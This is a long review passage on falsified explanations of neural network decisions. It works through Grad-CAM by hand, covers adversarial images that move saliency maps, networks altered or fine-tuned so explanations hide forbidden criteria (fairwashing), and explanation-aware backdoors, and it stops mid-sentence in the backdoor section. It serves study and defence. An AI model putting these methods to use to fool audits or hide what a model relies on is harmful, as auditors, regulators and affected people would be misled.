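# Falsified explanations of neural network decisions: how they are made, whether people notice, and how well they can be detected

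## What a saliency map shows and where it can be falsified

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method computes afterward. People mostly want these explanations for neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, often millions of them. Nobody can tell from those weights why a network refused a loan or flagged a scan. A post-hoc method takes one input and the decision on it and returns something a person can read, such as a short list of the features that mattered or a saliency map. A saliency map scores each part of the input (a pixel, a region or a word) for how much it supported the decision. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap.

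Such methods work with models of any complexity and do not require the owner to disclose the model, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually relied on. Because these methods stand outside the network, they can produce a picture that looks right but is not faithful. Someone can also cause this deliberately by changing the explanation while leaving the decision the same. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built such falsifications in the laboratory, shown them to people, and looked for ways to detect them.

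### Who relies on explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a stock example, in which a doctor uses a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor who knows the disease can decide whether to accept or overrule the prediction. Developers also use explanations to find faults. If a diagnostic model has learned to rely on patient ID numbers because they happened to correlate with the diagnosis in its training data, its accuracy figures will look good, but the ID will appear in the explanation.

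Auditors, regulators and people affected by a decision want grounds for challenging it. A mobile phone operator in Austria turned a customer away after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and contest the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for high-risk systems. The draft analysed by Bordt and colleagues required that users be able to interpret such a system's output, but Bordt and colleagues doubted that this amounted to a duty to explain individual decisions. The rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

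Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer tool and the doctors who use it are in a cooperative setting because they both want a helpful explanation. The setting is adversarial when a bank rejects a loan applicant, because the bank expects that the applicant may use the explanation in a complaint and so wants the decision to look incontestable. The bank usually also produces the explanation.

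### Grad-CAM, worked by hand

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the saliency method that several falsification studies target. The method works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the last convolutional layer, filters tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and the grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that the paper used.

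For a chosen class, such as "tiger cat", Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell, meaning how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly, and averages the gradients over the grid. It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

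L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

Here y is the score for the class before the network converts scores to probabilities, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is its weight, and L is the finished heatmap.

Suppose a toy network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first map has a 4 in the top left, the second has a 2 in the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. The gradients in the four cells of the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their average, 0.5, is the map's weight. The second map has a weight of -0.25, so a stronger response there lowers the class score.

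| Cell | 0.5 × first map | -0.25 × second map | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |

Even an unfalsified Grad-CAM map shows only the evidence in favour of a class. The heatmap here is bright in the top left corner and dark elsewhere. The network found evidence against the class in the bottom right, but that corner looks as dark as the two where it found nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately dropped the negative values because they reasoned that regions with those values probably belong to other classes, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating the object.

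*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) adapts the same computation to score words, in networks whose filters slide along a sentence, covering two, three or four words at a time. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so each filter contributes one phrase. The method sets negative gradients of the class score to zero, multiplies each response by its gradient, and scores a word by summing the products for all the phrases that contain it. This also discards negative evidence, but at an earlier step, before the summing. Suppose one filter responds to "really liked" with a value of 3 and a gradient of 0.4, which makes 1.2, and another responds to "liked this film" with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, which makes 0.5. Then "really" scores 1.2, "this" and "film" score 0.5 each, and "liked" scores 1.7.

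Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, probe a model with altered inputs instead of reading its feature maps. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random words or image patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the altered copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features. SHAP measures how the expected output changes as each feature becomes known, then averages that change over every order in which the features could be revealed.

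### Wrong by accident, wrong on purpose

A misleading explanation does not prove that someone meant to deceive. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains a prediction by the presence or absence of image patches, which cannot represent the sepia tone, so its explanation misses the real reason even when LIME is run correctly.

Explanation methods can also contradict one another when nobody has falsified their output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. A method that scores a feature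 by comparing the input with a version that lacks it needs a baseline to represent the feature's absence, and a black, blurred or average image can give different scores. They conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such assumptions.

"False" is hard to define here because there is no agreed true explanation to compare against. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) instead use a reference explanation, which is the output of an agreed method, such as Grad-CAM, applied honestly to the model that made the decision. The reference may be imperfect, but the recipient knows the method and its quirks and believes they are seeing its honest output. Falsification means presenting something else as that output. This definition settles the clear cases, but Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a grey area where people may disagree about whether an explanation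 is deceptive or just simplified. The definition also does not cover tampering with the model or the input, which lets someone apply the agreed method honestly and still get the map they wanted.

### The randomisation tests of 2018

The best-known check on saliency methods tests for accidental failure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that a map that explains a network should change when the network does. The first test replaces an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, in 17 steps from the output layer down, and compares the map at each step with the original. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that draws the same map for both networks cannot be explaining how images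 relate to labels, such as how a CT scan relates to a diagnosis.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation is a popular variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model, and edges often coincide with the object a viewer expects to see highlighted.

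The verdicts on particular methods are open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes depends on the data and the task. When images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed.

Even an undisputed pass on these tests does not protect against an adversary. The tests compare a normally trained network with one whose weights have been scrambled, or with one trained on scrambled labels. An adversary instead chooses weights that keep the decisions right and make the map wrong. To pass, a method's maps must depend on the weights, so the adversary can change the maps by changing the weights. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) picked Grad-CAM partly because it had passed, and altered a network so that Grad-CAM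 displayed a picture of their choosing while accuracy stayed practically the same. This is possible because Grad-CAM is computed from the internal feature maps and their gradients, as the formula above shows, and two networks can agree on every output while differing in both. Viering and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM useful for normally trained networks, but a recipient who sees only decisions and heatmaps cannot tell whether the network in use was trained normally.

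### Four places to intervene

Someone can change the input, the model, the finished explanation or the reported decision before a person reads the explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts the attacks mainly by whether they change the data, the model or both. Schneider and colleagues concentrate on deceivers who edit the explanation or the decision after the model has produced it.

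Anyone who handles the input before it reaches the model can alter it, such as a person who submits a photograph, a clinic employee who manages the scans, or a company that prepares test cases for an auditor. The typical attack changes an image too slightly for anyone to notice and moves the heatmap while keeping the decision the same. Motives are harder to find here than for the other three, because a person who can alter the input can often change the decision instead. Attacking the explanation makes sense when the attacker needs the decision to stay the same. A company might want to keep the heatmaps an auditor samples from highlighting a forbidden criterion, or an intruder might want to mislead a doctor who uses the heatmap to find a tumour. Selecting inputs can serve the same purpose as altering them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites work in which a company fools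 auditors by publishing a biased sample of its own decisions as evidence of fairness.

More people can tamper with the model. Besides the owner, Viering and colleagues name rogue employees, hackers who reach the servers, and outsiders who republish a tampered network online as an improved version. If a firm hires a cloud service to train its model, that service could tamper with it too. Any of them could install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so that the explanations look sound in every ordinary test. The owner's strongest motive is to profit from a criterion it is forbidden to use. Schneider and colleagues mention insurers, who can predict costs very well from an applicant's health records but are forbidden to use them in some countries. An insurer could keep using the records and train the network so that its explanations never show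 them. Researchers call this fairwashing, the use of an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* notes that real fairness can reduce performance, while platforms face outside pressure only to appear fair.

Editing the finished explanation takes the least skill. Whoever runs the software between the explanation method and the screen can set the score of "gender" to zero (omission) or multiply every score by a random factor (multiplicative noise). At a noise strength of 0.5, the 2 in the worked example would become a number between 1 and 3. Schneider and colleagues measure the damage as the distance between the edited scores and the reference explanation. If several honest explanations are available, the provider can also pick a convenient one without editing anything. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a carmaker that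 responds to a crash of its self-driving car with explanations pointing to the road or to human error.

Sales and secrecy are two commercial motives for falsifying explanations. Online shops attach explanations to their recommendations to make a purchase more likely, and a persuasive explanation serves that purpose better than a true one. Secrecy matters because each faithful explanation reveals how a model treats a whole group of similar cases, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out. A competitor who collects enough of these explanations can rebuild the model. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), companies that resist disclosure openly argue that rivals would free-ride on their investment and that innovation would suffer. Adding random noise to the scores would make the model harder to copy, but it would also misinform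 every customer who reads them. European law gives companies a way to protect their secrets without falsifying explanations. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the firm in the Dun & Bradstreet case had to explain its procedure but did not have to publish the algorithm. Where business secrets are at stake, the authority or court sees them and weighs the competing interests.

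Whoever passes on a model's result controls which decision is reported. Schneider and colleagues describe a bank employee who dislikes an applicant, refuses the loan, and blames the model's recommendation, with an explanation to match. They also describe a doctor who gives well-paying patients the treatment the model recommends but replaces it for other patients with whatever takes the least effort. In both cases, the person has already decided and wants to use the model to justify the decision.

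Grad-CAM makes this easy because it will draw a map for any class, including one the network rejected. Suppose the toy network decides between "grant" and "refuse", the worked example was the map for "grant", and the score for "refuse" is always the negative of the score for "grant". Computing the map for "refuse" then flips the signs of the weights, to -0.5 and 0.25. The top left becomes -2 and disappears from the map, the bottom right becomes 0.5, and the employee has a heatmap that supports a refusal the network never recommended. A check that looks only for edited explanations would find nothing wrong, because the heatmap is exactly what the agreed method gives for "refuse".

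## Experiments that change the image but not the decision

Making each pixel of a photograph very slightly brighter or darker can strongly affect a neural network's output, even though people cannot see the difference. Since 2013 researchers have used such changes to make networks misclassify images, and they call the altered images adversarial examples. To test Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until the VGG-16 network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals, which they took as evidence that Grad-CAM was robust. But they had altered the picture to change the network's decision, and they did not test alterations meant to change the map.

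Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack of that kind to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017).

### Searching for the altered image

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over all changes δ

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and class(x + δ) = class(x)

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, I is the saliency map, and D measures how much two maps differ. The bound ε keeps the change too small to see. Ghorbani and colleagues solved the problem in many small steps, using the network's gradients to find which pixel changes would increase D.

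They tried three versions of D. The first lowers the scores of the pixels that initially mattered most, the second moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third moves the relevance into a region the attacker has picked.

The main test attacked three explanation methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal responses with its responses to a reference image). The attack changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the explanation maps changed a lot. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated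 gradients was the hardest method to attack.

Some of this fragility appears without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. However, the overall shape of the heatmap changed little, so a viewer might not notice a difference even when few of the top pixels overlap. The shift in the heatmap's centre of mass was a better guide to whether it looked different, and the deliberate attacks moved that centre much further than the random changes did.

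*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) goes further and makes the map match any picture the attacker likes. The attack minimises

‖I(x′) − T‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, T is the target map, g gives the network's outputs and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second holds all the outputs in place, including the scores of the losing classes, so someone who monitors the network's confidence would see almost nothing. In one demonstration the heatmap spelled out a sentence announcing that it had been manipulated. In another, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat.

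Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, again on VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by around one thousandth. The six methods included plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. Three other networks gave comparable results. Neither study tested Grad-CAM.

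### Why a small step can turn the map

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results by the geometry of the network. A toy example is a network that takes two pixels, a and b, and outputs the larger value. A ReLU network can compute this as a + ReLU(b − a). The plain gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the output would rise if that pixel alone rose slightly.

| Pixel a | Pixel b | Output | Map score of a | Map score of b |
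|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 1 |

Each pixel changed by 0.1 and the output stayed the same, but all the relevance shifted from one pixel to the other. On a graph with a and b as its axes, the points with an output of 5.1 form a line with a right-angled corner at (5.1, 5.1). The gradient is always perpendicular to the line of equal output, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. To change the explanation but not the output, the attacker only has to move the input along the line past the corner.

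In a real network the line becomes a surface with one dimension fewer than the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are 150,527 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the output the same. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest, for 1,000 small images, and found that the two tended to be nearly perpendicular. This helps explain why an attacker can move the map without changing the decision.

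Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the map can turn. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are two images on the same surface of equal output, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface near the images, d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient never gets too close to zero. It also replaces ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, and β says how sharp the rounded corners are.

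The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. Moving a distance of 1 along a circle of radius 100 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, compared with 57 degrees on a circle of radius 1. ReLU networks have corners, where the curvature is infinite and the theorem gives no protection. If the toy network used softplus with β = 1, the scores of a and b would only go from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52. This is the reasoning behind smoothing as a defence. Another defence is to train the network on attacked images, which made gradient maps of handwritten digits more robust in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019).

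The theorem sets an upper bound on how much the map can change, so a sharply curved surface allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The proof covers only plain gradients. For the other methods, the evidence that curvature is the cause comes from experiments in which smoothing restored the original maps.

### Whether the new map is false

In the toy network, both maps are correct, because raising pixel a raises the output at the first point and raising pixel b raises it at the second. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attack: the saliency method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the network, not the method, is fragile.

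*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) extends the objection. The altered image may have a new region containing stronger features of the same class, which the network detects but people can't see. The network would then be relying on that region, and the new map would be faithful.

I think this objection succeeds against the claim that the explanation method has failed, but it does not help the person reading the map.

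A doctor who uses a heatmap to choose a biopsy site needs it to be informative about the tissue. If two scans look identical but their heatmaps highlight different places, at least one heatmap will lead the doctor to the wrong spot, even if it accurately describes the network.

Subramanya and colleagues designed an experiment in which the true cause of the network's error is known. They pasted a small square into the corner of a photograph and optimised its pixels until the network assigned the photograph to a chosen wrong class. Only the square had changed, so the cause of the error had to be inside it. On 50,000 ImageNet images, 76% of the Grad-CAM heatmap for the wrong class fell on an ordinary square optimised in this way. They then optimised a second square that also had to stay dark in the heatmap, and the share fell to 6.8%, less than the 8.2% of the image that the square covers. The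 second square was less successful at changing the classification, producing the chosen class for 78% of the images instead of nearly all.

This attack shows that Grad-CAM can miss a known cause of a decision. Because the attack changes the decision, it does not show that the heatmap can be changed while the class stays fixed. *SentiNet* (2018), which uses Grad-CAM to locate such squares, reports that changes spread over a whole image can reproduce a chosen Grad-CAM heatmap almost exactly, because the formula is differentiable and an attacker can optimise against it. Changes confined to one area affected the heatmap only nearby.

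### X-Shift and models that match images to text

Most early attacks were on networks that sort images into fixed classes. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extends them to CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP cuts the image into patches and represents both patches and text as lists of numbers, so a heatmap can show how similar each patch is to a word such as "bench".

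The X-Shift attack alters the image so that some patches resemble a different text, such as "ground", while the image as a whole still matches "bench" best. Babadi and Karimipour measured the effect by comparing the sets of highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no patches in common.

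| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The columns are three versions of CLIP. An overlap of 0.45 means that roughly 62% of the top patches were still top patches after the attack. On Flickr30k, about 84% to 93% were, so those maps hardly changed. Babadi and Karimipour describe the manipulation as consistent across datasets, which is hard to reconcile with this spread.

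The evidence that the decisions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. In the main results, no text's probability changed by more than 0.004. That doesn't prove the decisions were unchanged, because in a separate comparison, ordinary attacks that did flip the decision changed the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. In that comparison, X-Shift is recorded as leaving the decision unchanged on two of the CLIP models.

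In another test, Babadi and Karimipour removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. Without the term meant to move the heatmap, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. Lower overlap means a stronger effect, so by their own measure the heatmap moved more without the term. They nevertheless concluded that the term is necessary.

The X-Shift paper also says that the method needs no access to the model's parameters. But the algorithm computes gradients through the model at every step, which in practice requires a copy of the model or an interface that supplies gradients. This is easy to get for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers would not be exposed in the same way.

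### An attack that uses only the outputs

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs no gradients, only access to the system's predictions and explanations. Given a picture of a dog, the attacker finds the class the model ranks second, say "cat", and picks a cat picture that the model classifies with high confidence. The explanation of the cat picture shows which of its pixels matter most, and the attacker blends those pixels faintly into the dog picture in a single step. Baniecki and Biecek had noted earlier attacks that worked without model access, but those relied on a longer search.

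Pesce and colleagues tested images from 500 ImageNet classes on two networks, ResNet-18, which is convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They added up the differences between the old and new maps and divided by the total of the old one, and they compared the attack with random noise at matching settings. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT, at the faintest blend:

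| Share of the cat picture's supporting pixels used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it did little better than noise until it used a large share of the pixels, and at 1% or 5% of the pixels, noise changed the map more at every blend strength. The measure counts scattered changes the same as a bright spot that moves, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the map highlights a different part of the image.

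The faint blends changed the model's confidence by one or two percentage points on average, and the strongest by up to 17 points on ResNet-18. Pesce and colleagues call the altered images undetectable to the eye based on a similarity index, a formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure, but they did not ask anyone to look for the alteration. Babadi and Karimipour imagine a radiologist who doubts a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the heatmap points to the wrong part of the lung, but they tested no radiologists. These attacks show that such images exist, but not whether the maps would mislead anyone.

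### Other explanation methods and other models

An attacker often does not know which explanation method the recipient will use. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) tests how much this matters. Rieger and Hansen altered 100 images so that Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16 produced a chosen map, then explained the same images with LRP. For most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target. An average of three methods was also harder to manipulate than any one of them, even when the attacker knew which three were used. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) likewise found that transfer between explanation methods "seems low", though its attack also changes the decision.

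Some attacks, however, also affect explanation methods other than the one they target. The squares that Subramanya and colleagues hid from Grad-CAM were also missed by a method that covers parts of the image one at a time and measures how the output changes. Babadi and Karimipour report that X-Shift disturbs three other kinds of heatmap, but they show this only in pictures. They also concede that those methods give blurry, unreliable maps for CLIP even on unaltered images.

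An attacker without access to the target model has to make the altered images on a different one, so it matters whether their effect transfers. Babadi and Karimipour made altered images on one CLIP model and tried them on the other two. The overlap was 0.44 to 0.58 on the model used to make the images and 0.59 to 0.86 on the others. Images made on ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on ViT-B/16 as on ViT-B/32 itself, while those made on ViT-L/14 lost most of their effect on other models. They did not report a comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the transferred effect may be ordinary fragility.

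*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports on the reverse attack, which changes the decision but keeps the explanation looking normal, using series of measurements instead of images. Series altered to attack one pair of classifier and explanation method also worked on a separately trained pair, and transferred better than series made with two older attacks. However, the two pairs used closely related explanation methods, and the attacker still needed full access to the first pair.

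None of these image studies reports what happens when someone crops or compresses the altered picture. Both operations disturb the small pixel differences the attacks depend on, and a photograph uploaded from a phone may go through either before it reaches the network.

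## Experiments that change the network behind the explanation

Whoever supplies the network can falsify the explanations of all images at once, including future ones, whereas an attacker who edits images has to get access to each image before it reaches the network. A recipient who runs Grad-CAM correctly on an unaltered photograph still gets a false map. Repeating the computation doesn't expose the falsification, because the network gives the same map every time.

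### Why accuracy tests leave room for a false map

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, Pasliev and colleagues showed geometrically why a supplier can manipulate a network's explanations without hurting its accuracy. Training and accuracy tests determine what a network does with realistic inputs, which are a tiny part of all possible inputs. Almost any random grid of pixels, for example, looks like static. A gradient map depends on changes to single pixels, most of which lead away from realistic images. Accuracy tests don't cover those directions, so the supplier can set the gradient there at will.

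Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans by a weighted sum. Gender counts as 1 for men and -1 for women and has a weight of 0.9, while income has a weight of 0.1, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add a thousand times this expression to the sum without changing any decision. For a woman whose income is 1 on the model's scale, the sums are:

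| Feature | Value | Original weight | Original contribution | Altered weight | Altered contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | -1 | 0.9 | -0.9 | 0.9 | -0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | -1000 | -400 |
| Sum | | | -0.8 | | -0.8 |

An explanation that lists each contribution now makes income and taxes look hundreds of times more important than gender. A careful reader could recover the truth by adding the two financial entries, which sum to 0.1. With thousands of pixels instead of three features, nobody could do this by eye.

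Anders and colleagues also proved a general version. Suppose realistic inputs vary in only d independent directions, although each input has D values. Then for any network and any target map, there is a second network that gives the same output on every realistic input and whose gradient map satisfies

average squared error ≤ d / D

The error is the difference between the map and the target, with all scores rescaled to lie between -0.5 and 0.5. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If such images varied in only 30 directions, the error would be below 0.01.

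The theorem guarantees that the second network exists but doesn't provide a way to train it. Anders and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning, or continuing to train an already trained network. They used three sets of small images and made the explanation of every image show the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical.

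### Four altered networks

Viering and colleagues had already built such networks by hand in 2019 to target Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, so one extra map with huge values and a huge weight outweighs all the others.

In the toy network used earlier to explain Grad-CAM, the original heatmap had a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Suppose someone adds a third feature map, with a weight of 10, that always has 1,000 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. The heatmap now has 10,000 in the bottom left. Software usually rescales a heatmap so that the brightest cell is 1, so the top left corner drops to 0.0002 and looks black.

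The extra map also adds 10,000 to the class score for every image, so a later step in the network can subtract 10,000 to restore the original score. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient. The extra map makes up the whole explanation, even though the network never uses it to tell one image from another.

Viering and colleagues altered VGG-16 in four ways and tested the results on the ImageNet validation images:

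| Network | What Grad-CAM shows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Honest heatmap | 71.592% |
| Flat | The same uniform colour for every image | 71.594% |
| Smiley | The same smiley face for every image | 71.594% |
| Random | A different meaningless pattern for each image | 71.592% |
| Backdoor | Honest heatmap, unless the image contains a smiley sticker | 71.592% |

The tiny differences in accuracy come from rounding errors. The random patterns come from a small untrained network that Viering and colleagues attached as a side branch. In the backdoored network, the heatmap shifts to the stickers whenever the image contains any. Adding three stickers to each image reduced accuracy to 69.048%, but the original network's accuracy fell by exactly as much, so the tampering did not cause the drop.

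In theory, the flat and smiley networks give exactly the same scores as the original for every input, but Grad-CAM produces different explanations for all three. Grad-CAM therefore violates implementation invariance, which some researchers have proposed as a rule for explanation methods and which requires that two networks with identical outputs receive identical explanations.

Viering and colleagues had to change the structure of all four networks, so anyone who reads the code or displays the architecture may find the extra parts. They expected that changing only the weights could produce the same effect.

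### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the explanation

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this by fine-tuning ordinary networks to minimise

classification loss + λ × explanation penalty

The first term keeps the decisions accurate, the second grows as the explanation moves further from the one the manipulator wants, and λ sets the balance between them. The network's structure stays the same.

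Heo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of manipulation. Passive fooling makes the explanation uninformative. One version moves the relevance to the frame of the image, another lowers the scores of the pixels that originally mattered most, and a third shifts the heatmap's centre of mass. Active fooling makes the explanation point to something specific and wrong. They assembled pictures of an elephant and a fire engine together and trained the network to swap the two explanations, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted the fire engine and vice versa.

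The table shows the percentage of images on which manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM succeeded. The passive results come from 10,000 ImageNet images and the active ones from 200 assembled pictures.

| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: relevance moved to the frame | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Passive: top pixels lowered | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Passive: centre of mass shifted | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
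| Active: map for "elephant" swapped | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Active: map for "fire engine" swapped | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

Passive fooling worked on all three networks. The swap worked in both directions only on ResNet50. On VGG19, the map for "fire engine" moved to the elephant, but the map for "elephant" did not move. These results depend on the success thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose.

Across all their manipulations, the networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, from starting accuracies of 72% to 76%. The average loss was 1.6 points, far more than in Viering's networks. A client could notice a drop of three points, but only if they knew the original network's accuracy.

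Heo and colleagues also tested whether fooling one explanation method fools others. Fine-tuning against LRP often changed the Grad-CAM maps too. When the aim was to shift the centre of mass, it did so on 50% to 67% of images. Fine-tuning against Grad-CAM usually had little effect on LRP, succeeding on fewer than 6% of images in six of nine passive tests. Some transfer may occur because both methods use gradients in some form, but Heo and colleagues could not explain why it is much stronger in one direction. In one case, the elephant swap on ResNet50, fine-tuning against LRP even worked better on Grad-CAM than on LRP itself, succeeding on 75% to 90% of images compared with about a third.

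A changed map might still be faithful if the fine-tuning had also changed what the network relies on. To test this, Heo and colleagues disturbed parts of each image in order of their relevance scores and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they followed the original maps, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks deteriorated almost identically, so both networks still relied on much the same regions. When they followed the manipulated maps, the predictions deteriorated more slowly than when they disturbed regions at random. The manipulated maps were therefore worse than chance at identifying the regions the network relied on. Heo and colleagues ran this test on only one of their manipulated networks, a DenseNet121 fine-tuned to lower the relevance scores of the top pixels.

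In one example about fairness, they trained a network to predict people's income from census data, and its LRP explanation gave high scores to race and sex. After they fine-tuned the network, its accuracy was essentially the same, but the two features had disappeared from the explanation.

### Backdoors that control the explanation

Someone who looks at enough maps may catch a network that always produces false ones. A backdoored network produces them only when the input contains a trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, fine-tuned networks so that the trigger controls both the decision and the map. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that classified 91.9% of them correctly. The trigger was a white square covering 1.6% of the picture. They obtained three outcomes, each with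 plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a variant of LRP.

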